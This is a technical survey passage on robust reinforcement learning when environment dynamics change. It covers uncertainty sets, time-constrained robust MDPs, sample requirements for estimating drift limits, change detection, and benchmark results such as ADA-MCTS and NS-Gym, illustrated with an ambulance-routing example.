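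Rectangularity is essential here. Suppose an ambulance starts at the northern depot and earns 1 for each step it stays put. Traffic follows a blend of two patterns, one that always sends the ambulance north and one that always sends it south. The same blend applies at both depots, so the set isn't rectangular. With γ = 0.9, the worst fixed blend still gives a value of about 5. But if the two patterns alternate, starting with the southward one, the ambulance moves at every step and earns nothing, so a lower bound computed from fixed blends alone would be badly wrong. This is a version of an example by Grand-Clément.

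The old policy also has a floor, which the city finds without retraining by solving the same equation with the old policy's action in place of the maximum. On the two-state chain with η = 0.1, this floor is 6.90, the same value that Lobel and Parr's bound gives. In other MDPs the floor can be higher than their bound implies, because it is computed from the actual states and rewards rather than the worst possible ones.

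Robust training can raise the floor a lot while giving up little value if nothing changes. In the earlier example of a crew with two routines, A was worth 3.10 at training and B 3.03, so the old policy chose A. With η = 0.1, the opponent can remove A's entire chance of reaching the good state, so A's floor is 0. It can at most double B's chance of reaching the bad state, so B's floor is 0.44/0.19 = 2.32. Robust training therefore chooses B. The crew earns 0.07 less if nothing changes, but it earns 6.14 instead of 0 if the two destinations swap.

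### The price of caution

Robust training with the whole L1 ball would not have helped on the two grids of Pettet and colleagues. If the training dynamics are those of the Frozen Lake with good grip, the ball lets the opponent move η/2 of the probability from the intended cell to any cell on the map, including a hole on the far side. Every move then looks equally dangerous wherever the agent stands, so the best defence is to make as few moves as possible, which the old policy already does.

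The same happens in Cliff Walking, where the robust policy would still walk along the edge. At η = 0.2 its floor is 0.22, although the detour along the top row is worth about 0.81 on the actual slippery cliff. Training this way would be equivalent to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The shape of the permitted set can matter more than its size. If the set allowed slips only into neighbouring cells, the edge would look more dangerous than the top row, and robust training would find the detour.

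Even when robust training changes the policy, the new policy can do worse if the real change is mild. The action discussed earlier has an expected next value of 7.8 and a worst case of 5.8. A second action leads with certainty to a state worth 7.5 when nothing changes. The opponent can also move 0.2 of this action's probability to the state worth 0, which gives a worst case of 6. If both actions earn the same immediate reward, robust training chooses the second and gives up 0.3 when nothing changes. If the real change moves the same share of probability to the state worth 0 for both actions, the second action is better only if that share exceeds 0.12, an L1 distance of 0.24.

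Local changes are more of a problem. If one bridge may close, η must be 2 for the whole city, which lets the opponent send every ambulance to the worst state after every action. The city's actions then have no effect on the future in this model, so the robust policy takes the highest immediate reward. Giving each state and action its own limit, such as 2 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else, fixes this. The set of permitted changes is still rectangular, so the equation applies, but the city has to know in advance which bridge might close.

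### Limiting how fast the opponent can act

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, object that rectangular sets allow drastic changes from one step to the next. They give the example of a pendulum. A rectangular opponent could choose a new mass and length for it at every step, while a real rod wears down slowly. They therefore describe the dynamics by a short list of parameters ψ, such as mass and length, which applies to all states and actions at once, and require that

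‖ψ_{t+1} − ψ_t‖ ≤ L.

This is a Lipschitz limit on the parameters rather than on the transition probabilities. Another of the paper's examples is traffic in a busy town, where a single parameter could describe how heavy the traffic is on every road.

The worst case now depends on where the parameters are, so they add ψ to the state:

V(s,ψ) = max over a of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P_{ψ+b}(s'|s,a) V(s',ψ+b) ].

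In general, the policy may also be random. The opponent chooses a small change b, and the next decision starts from ψ + b. This keeps the link between consecutive time steps that RATS drops. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a unique solution even without rectangularity. However, the resulting policy needs the value of ψ at every time step.

For policies that can't observe ψ, they prove a weaker result, that the worst-case return changes by at most

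γL_P/(1−γ)² + L_r/(1−γ)

per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. Zouitine and colleagues take the two limits from Lecarpentier and Rachelson but measure L_P in L1 instead of W1, and so avoid the error in Property 6. The first term is the bound of Pettet and colleagues for a single step of drift.

The bound is uninformative for the paper's own experiments, which use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a deterministic physics engine. As with gravity in CartPole, almost any change in a robot's mass therefore requires the largest possible limit, L_P = 2. At γ = 0.99, the bound then allows the return to change by up to 19,800 per step, although no return can exceed 100.

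### What the speed limit gains in experiments

The experiments use five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. For the one-legged Hopper, these are ground friction and the masses of its torso and thigh. Zouitine and colleagues rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 0.001, so the parameters can travel a distance of at most 1 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

The experiments compare several training methods. TD3, a standard algorithm, trains on the reference parameters only, and domain randomisation trains on parameters drawn at random. M2TD3 trains against the worst parameters without limiting how fast they change, and TC-M2TD3 adds that limit. Neither M2TD3 nor TC-M2TD3 observes the parameters when choosing actions. Each finished policy then faces a new opponent, trained against it to measure the worst case under slow drift. Each policy is also tested on a grid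 of 1,000 fixed parameter settings, and the worst result is recorded. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs.

| Robot | TD3, drift | Domain randomisation, drift | M2TD3, drift | TC-M2TD3, drift | M2TD3, worst fixed | TC-M2TD3, worst fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,259 | 7,247 | 5,622 | 7,181 | 2,323 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,808 | 4,986 | 3,671 | 6,516 | 2,032 | 3,287 |
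| Hopper | 777 | 1,642 | 1,120 | 2,511 | 274 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 104,877 | 109,618 | 102,839 | 129,183 | 71,901 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 1,893 | 4,380 | 4,078 | 4,964 | 2,214 | 2,604 |

Under slow drift, TC-M2TD3 earns between 22% and 124% more than M2TD3. Zouitine and colleagues describe the gain as up to 2.9-fold, but this refers to a scale on which TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, averaged over the robots. (The scale is also doubtful for HumanoidStandup, where TD3 actually earned slightly more than M2TD3.)

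Domain randomisation, which doesn't train for the worst case, also beats M2TD3 on all five robots. M2TD3 does badly even when no opponent chooses the changes. In five further tests the parameters followed a preset or random path, and on Hopper plain TD3 beat M2TD3 every time. When the parameters moved in a straight line, for example, TD3 scored 1,722, M2TD3 scored 970 and TC-M2TD3 scored 2,228. This is fairly strong evidence that training against an opponent without a speed limit can make a policy too cautious.

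The last two columns are closer to the situation after an abrupt change, when the parameters have moved and then stay fixed. TC-M2TD3 is ahead on four robots, but only its lead on HalfCheetah is large compared with the variation between training runs. On Ant it has none of the protection that M2TD3 provided. An opponent that can only change the parameters slowly can also leave them unchanged, so if the drift tests had started from the worst setting, TC-M2TD3 could not have scored 7,181 against a perfect opponent. The high scores under drift therefore depend on a favourable starting point, and a city that expects a sudden jam shouldn't rely on them.

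The version that observes ψ, which has the convergence guarantee, beats TC-M2TD3 under drift on every robot except HumanoidStandup. Another version, which gets the previous state and action as clues to ψ, has mixed results. M2TD3 takes 16 hours to train with or without the speed limit, and TD3 takes 14. But as Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to know the parameters during training and choose a range that covers what will happen. An unanticipated kind of congestion may not correspond to any parameter.

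### How much data robust training needs

So far the training dynamics were known exactly. If the city has to learn them from samples, one might expect robust training to need more data, because it must find the worst case as well. For several kinds of limit it needs no more, and sometimes much less. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) lists the best possible rates. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

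SA / ((1−γ)³ e²)

samples to find a policy within e of the best, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. When the permitted set is a ball of radius δ in an Lp distance, a family that includes L1, the number is about

SA / ((1−γ)² e²) × min(1/δ, 1/(1−γ)).

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. With 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the first gives a billion samples and the second gives 50 million at δ = 0.2. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern for total variation, where robust learning is never harder than ordinary learning and gets easier once the radius exceeds roughly 1−γ.

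This is because the opponent makes the states more alike. From any state, it can move a share σ of the probability to the worst state, where σ is the radius in total variation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of the best and worst states then differ by at most 1/(1−γ(1−σ)). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 this limit is about 9.2, compared with 100 without the opponent, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less. But the smaller sample only guarantees a policy whose worst-case value is close to the best possible, and that policy may not be good for the roads as they are.

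Wasserstein sets can need far more data when the random part of the dynamics has many dimensions. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) uses a bound under which the probability of a W1 error above e shrinks like exp(−cNe^m), where N is the number of samples, c is a constant and m is the dimension of the random disturbance. Halving the error at the same confidence therefore takes 2^m times as many samples, or 8 times for m = 3 and about 1,000 times for m = 10. With these sets, the robust optimal cost is, with high probability, an upper bound on the policy's true cost, and enough data can make the policy's loss relative to the best policy arbitrarily small.

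Some services are judged by their long-run average performance, without discounting. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for total variation sets in this setting, under both kinds of rectangularity. For Wasserstein sets, *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a small radius, so that no permitted dynamics can make part of the state space unreachable. Suppose neighbouring zones are one unit apart, and under every policy an ambulance has at least a 1% chance of being in any given zone five steps later. The radius must then be below 0.01/(2 × 5) = 0.001 zones. The sudden traffic breakdown on the example road was a change of 0.4 zones, 400 times this limit.

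## Estimating the limit from data

The city needs a value for η or L_p before it can use any of these guarantees. It observes only outcomes, such as whether an ambulance reached the next zone, so it has to estimate the new transition probabilities from its records and allow for estimation error.

### How many observations η requires

Suppose that after the change, the service takes the same action in the same state n times and counts how often each next state follows. These frequencies form an estimate P̂ of the true distribution P. If S next states are possible, then for any error x,

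Pr(‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ x) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−n x²/2).

The L1 error is twice the largest amount by which the estimated probability of any set of next states exceeds the true probability. With S states, there are 2^S such sets, and the estimate is always exact for two of them, the empty set and the set of all states. For each of the others, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the estimate from n samples is too high by x/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nx²/2). Adding these bounds shows that the L1 error is x or more with probability at most (2^S − 2) exp(−nx²/2).

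With 10 possible next states, x = 0.2 and 95% confidence, n must be at least 2 ln(1022/0.05)/0.04 = 496.3, so the city needs 497 observations.

*Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) traces the inequality to a theorem by Weissman and colleagues, who prove a slightly stronger version. Their exponent is −nφx²/4, where φ is at least 2 and is larger when one outcome is very likely. If the city knew that one of the ten outcomes had a probability of at least 0.9, 362 observations would be enough. *On the Robustness of Information-Theoretic Privacy Measures and Mechanisms* (2018) gives the same theorem, then replaces 2^S − 2 with the simpler and larger e^S, which raises the requirement from 497 to 650. A different bound in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) requires 787 observations here, but it requires fewer than the bound with 2^S − 2 when there are more than about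 160 possible outcomes.

These figures are for one state-action pair, but η has to cover every pair. In a city with 1,000 pairs, 95% confidence in all the estimates at once requires 842 observations of each pair. At one decision a minute, that takes 19 months even if the service visits every pair equally often. The figures also assume ten possible outcomes. If congestion might send an ambulance to any of 1,000 states, a single pair needs about 34,800 observations under the formula above.

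To get η, the city adds the possible error to the distance between P̂ and the training distribution. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.1 with ten equally likely outcomes and 497 observations, so the city would have to set η to about 0.3. But with Theorem 1, the test of whether the old best action is still best can succeed only if η is below 0.056 at γ = 0.9, or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Even if P̂ matched the training distribution exactly, the city would need about 6,300 and 794,000 observations of each pair, respectively, to certify limits that small.

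A better estimator can't reduce the number of samples much, because in the worst case any method of estimating the distribution needs a number proportional to S/x². The city could instead estimate the distance from the training distribution without first estimating the new distribution. Jiao, Han and Weissman show in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* that when there are many outcomes, the best such method does about as well with n samples as estimating the distribution first does with n ln n. If the number of possible outcomes is unlimited, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer point out that no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for every distribution. The city must then collect the data first and calculate an error bound from them.

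The inequality also assumes that the probabilities stay the same while the city collects its data. On the example road, gradual congestion lowered the chance of success by 0.01 per step for 40 steps. Suppose an ambulance tries the road once per step, and the city uses the latest 26 attempts. Some of these were made when the road was clearer, so the estimate is out of date by an L1 distance of about 0.25. At 95% confidence, random error may add up to another 0.53. The total is almost 0.8, about as large as the whole change. The best choice is still about 26 attempts, because using fewer would increase the random error and using more would make the estimate further out of date.

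### Roads that nobody uses

The city can't learn about one road from observations of another unless it assumes the two are related. Without such an assumption, η stays at 2 if even one state-action pair has no data after the change.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for an operator whose simulator was accurate when it was built, before a hidden variable, such as the level of demand, changed. They prove that the operator's data cannot determine the average outcome of an action in a state where nobody takes it, because two systems can match in everything the operator observes and still differ there. If the operator keeps updating the simulator separately for each state-action pair, the simulator keeps its old values for the unused pairs forever, which they call lock-in.

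Lock-in can lose a lot of reward. Suppose repair crews improve a back road a little at every step that the ambulances stay on the main road. The back road's reward per step rises by 0.01 each time and overtakes the main road's at step 50. The data from the main road never change, so the service never switches. If the run ends 200 steps after the crossing, the best plan is to stay on the main road for another 100 steps and then switch, which earns about 100 more than never switching. If the run ends 400 steps after the crossing, switching after 200 earns about 400 more. Parikh and colleagues prove that in an example of this kind the loss grows with the square of the time, however often the operator updates the simulator.

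Data from some roads can help estimate others if a few known traffic patterns affect them all. Suppose an ambulance reaches the next zone on the main road with probability 0.9 in clear traffic and 0.5 in a jam, and crosses an unused bridge with probability 0.95 in clear traffic and 0.2 in a jam. If the main road's success rate is now 0.7, traffic must be jammed half the time, so the chance of crossing the bridge is 0.575. But add a third pattern, in which the bridge is closed and the main road is jammed as before. The main road's success rate is the same in both kinds of jam, so the chance of crossing the bridge may be anywhere from 0.475 to 0.575. Parikh and colleagues give the general condition for determining the frequencies of K patterns, which is that the visited pairs provide K independent equations, counting the requirement that the frequencies add up to 1. This method works only if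 someone has listed the patterns in advance, which is difficult with unexpected congestion.

### Why past drift cannot certify L_p

Because L_p has to hold between any two moments, including future ones, past data can show that a proposed L_p is too small but never that it is large enough. On the example road, the data may support L_p = 0.01 for years, until the first sudden breakdown raises the required value to 0.4. Parikh and colleagues assume a similar limit, a cap on how far the distribution of the hidden variable moves per period in W1 distance, and note that a larger sudden shock violates it.

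A long period without breakdowns is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose breakdowns are equally likely at every step and independent of each other, and the city has seen none in 1,000 steps. At 95% confidence, it can't rule out a probability of 0.003 per step. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakdown would be 95% over the next 1,000 steps, and it would stay below 5% only for the next 17. This calculation also assumes that breakdowns won't become more common, and it gives a probability, whereas a Lipschitz limit allows no exceptions.

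Even the past rate of drift is hard to measure. During the 40 steps of gradual congestion, an ambulance that tries the road once per step succeeds about 16 times in the first 20 attempts and 12 times in the next 20. Dividing the difference in success rates by 20 steps gives the correct drift of 0.01 per step, but with a 95% margin of error of about 0.014, so the data are consistent with no drift. Checking whether the chance of success fell gradually or all at once would require shorter intervals, which would contain too few attempts unless many ambulances used the road at the same time.

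A realistic L_p therefore has to come from knowledge of the mechanism, such as how quickly a machine part wears down. Some learners work without a known variation budget, but they adjust only after losing reward. A worst-case planner, however, needs L_p before it acts.

### Detecting that something has changed

It takes far less data to notice a change than to measure it. Research on quickest change detection looks for rules that raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change, for a given rate of false alarms. A standard rule is the cumulative sum test, which Page proposed in 1954. After each observation x, one updates a score:

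W ← max(0, W + ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x))),

where P₀ is the distribution before the change and P₁ the one expected after it. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. The average time to a false alarm is then at least e^h steps, and the average delay after a real change is roughly h divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P₁ from P₀.

On the example road, the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Each success lowers the score by 0.59, though never below zero, and each failure raises it by 1.61. With h = 9.21, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 attempts apart, or about a week at one attempt a minute. After a sudden breakdown, the score rises by 0.51 per attempt on average, so the alarm goes off after about 18 attempts. Estimating the new distribution to within an L1 error of 0.2 would take 185 attempts. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, with a delay of about 750 attempts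 if the chance of success falls only to 0.85.

Whether 18 attempts is fast enough depends on the horizon. If each attempt is one step, the steps before the alarm account for 85% of the total discounted weight at γ = 0.9 and 17% at γ = 0.99. On the chain of two states, where an ambulance never broke down in training, the first breakdown proves that the dynamics have changed, but by then that ambulance has lost all its future rewards.

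An alarm doesn't give a value for η or L_p, and it can't detect a change on a road that nobody uses. Parikh and colleagues prove that detecting such a change requires giving up some reward. Suppose that each trial of an unused road loses at least 2 units of reward if nothing has changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real change must then lose an average of at least 2 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 1.7 units when nothing has changed. If the city is willing to lose only 0.1 units at each of ten reviews, for a total of 1, its chance of detecting the change is at most 55%. These losses are minimums, since one trial is rarely enough to detect a change when outcomes are random.

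### Paying for the missing data

Parikh and colleagues simulate 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. If customers want more than the old policy stocks, a machine sells out, and its records don't show how much more it could have sold. The operator can keep the old policy, update the simulator from ordinary sales, try other orders at any machine, or run limited experiments on some machines. The simulator predicts the cost of each experiment, and the operator sets a cap on that cost.

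When unsold stock is cheap, none of these strategies earns more than about 3% above the old policy. The differences are largest when mistakes are expensive and demand shifts in every zone in ways the sales records don't show. The experiments then earn a median of 72% more than the old policy, compared with 51% for updating from ordinary sales and 50% and 35% for two methods that explore at every machine. If demand hasn't changed, the experiments usually cost about 2% of the old policy's value, while the exploring methods lose between 16% and 96%.

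The comparison is somewhat biased towards the experiments, because Parikh and colleagues tuned them on nine of the 25 scenarios in each group but used one setting throughout for each exploring method. The simulator helped to decide whether to experiment and to estimate what an experiment would cost, but choosing the experiments at random worked as well as using the simulator's ranking.

### Acting before the new dynamics are known

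PA-MCTS and RATS assume a correct model of the current dynamics. *Act as You Learn* drops this assumption. Its method, ADA-MCTS, only requires the agent to be told that a change has occurred. The agent then learns a new model from experience. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks as the agent collects data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains.

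ADA-MCTS estimates both the uncertainty from limited data and the randomness in the transitions with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. ADA-MCTS draws several sets of weights, and each set predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. If the means differ a lot between sets, the uncertainty from limited data is high for that state and action. The average of the predicted variances measures the randomness. On a slippery cell that the agent has visited many times, the means should agree while the variances stay high.

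During the search, the program compares both uncertainties with those of the old model. If epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.02 higher and aleatoric uncertainty is no higher, the search samples the next state from the new model. Otherwise it assumes the worst next state possible under the old model. This method requires neither η nor L_p, but it is more pessimistic than planning with most limits would be, and it ignores outcomes that were impossible before the change.

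The program averages aleatoric uncertainty over many states and actions, so if the whole lake becomes more slippery, the average exceeds the threshold for chance and the condition fails everywhere. An agent with accurate estimates then stays cautious however much it learns. This fits the paper's ablation tests, in which learning gave an advantage over purely cautious search mainly when the dynamics became more predictable.

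In the experiments, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.7 before the change. The table gives average discounted rewards for some of the new probabilities. RATS and MCTS have the true new dynamics here, while ADA-MCTS has to learn them.

| Environment and new probability | MCTS, true model | RATS, true model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.778 |
| Cliff Walking, 1.0 | 0.951 | 0.750 | 0.694 |
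| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | −0.882 | 0.401 | 0.426 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.0 | 0.988 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.697 | −0.660 | −0.642 |
| Bridge, 1.0 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 0.183 |

ADA-MCTS beats the fully informed RATS in 16 of the 18 settings. The two exceptions both have a probability of 1.0, though the paper's caption mentions only one of them. However, RATS searched only three steps ahead because deeper searches took hours per decision, and MCTS with the true model does very badly on the slippery lake, even though the lake has only 16 cells. The results therefore show that cautious search can make up for a missing model when the alternatives are weak planners, but not that the model has little value.

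The setting also makes learning easier than it would be in a city with one closed bridge. The agent plays repeated episodes and starts updating its model after 50 transitions, far fewer than the 497 observations for a single pair. This can work because the ice is equally slippery everywhere, so a network can apply what it learned in one cell to the others.

### What the agent is told

In NS-Gym, Keplinger and colleagues describe a monitor that detects changes and a separate component that updates the model. The toolkit offers three levels of information: a signal that something has changed, the size of the change, and a model of the environment for planning. If the agent also learns the size of the change, the model describes the current dynamics; otherwise, it describes the original dynamics. ADA-MCTS needs the first level, and PA-MCTS needs the third. A limit such as η corresponds to the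 second, but the published scores compare only agents with and without an up-to-date model. The toolkit reports changes without delays or false alarms, which a real detector could not do.

Keplinger and colleagues test six methods. The table gives their average total rewards after a single change, with PA-MCTS at α = 0.5. The number after each grid is the new probability of moving as intended, and the number after CartPole is the pole's new mass, originally 0.1. Agents without the new model plan with the old one, except ADA-MCTS, which learns.

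| Setting | New model? | MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN | PA-MCTS | ADA-MCTS | RATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | No | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – | 0.61 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | No | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.82 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.98 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | Yes | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.82 | −0.12 | – | 0.34 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.6 | No | −1,217 | 7 | −1,018 | −375 | −1,020 | −315 |
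| Cliff Walking, 0.6 | Yes | −1,163 | −0.5 | −246 | −496 | – | −401 |
| CartPole, 1.5 | No | 641 | 273 | 139 | 118 | – | – |
| CartPole, 1.5 | Yes | 679 | 902 | 231 | 124 | – | – |

Keplinger and colleagues conclude that the extra information generally helps most methods, but the evidence is mixed after a single change. With the new model, MCTS does better in five of the 11 settings and worse in five, while RATS does better in four of its nine settings and worse in four. A correct model apparently helps little if the planner searches too little to exploit it. The gains can be much larger when the dynamics keep changing. In CartPole with a pole that gets heavier at every step, an up-to-date model raises MCTS from 149 steps to 703, and PA-MCTS with α = 0.25 from 109 to 1,392.

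The scores also cast doubt on the advantage of ADA-MCTS. Without the new model, RATS beats ADA-MCTS in six of the nine grid settings, including all three in Cliff Walking, where ADA-MCTS had won clearly in its own paper. The two tests differ in their rewards and starting dynamics. On Frozen Lake, Keplinger and colleagues also gave ADA-MCTS only 100 search iterations per decision instead of 30,000.

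NS-Gym can also calculate the size of a change from the two transition functions, using a measure called the PAMCTS-Bound. This is the largest change in any single transition probability, whereas the η of Pettet and colleagues adds up the changes over all next states, so the two differ despite the name. When Frozen Lake goes from 0.7 to 0.4, the PAMCTS-Bound is 0.3, but η is 0.6. The difference can be much larger. If an action led to ten states with probability 0.1 each and now leads to ten others with the same probabilities, the PAMCTS-Bound is 0.1 and η is 2. Using the PAMCTS-Bound as η in Theorem 1 therefore gives a bound that is too low.
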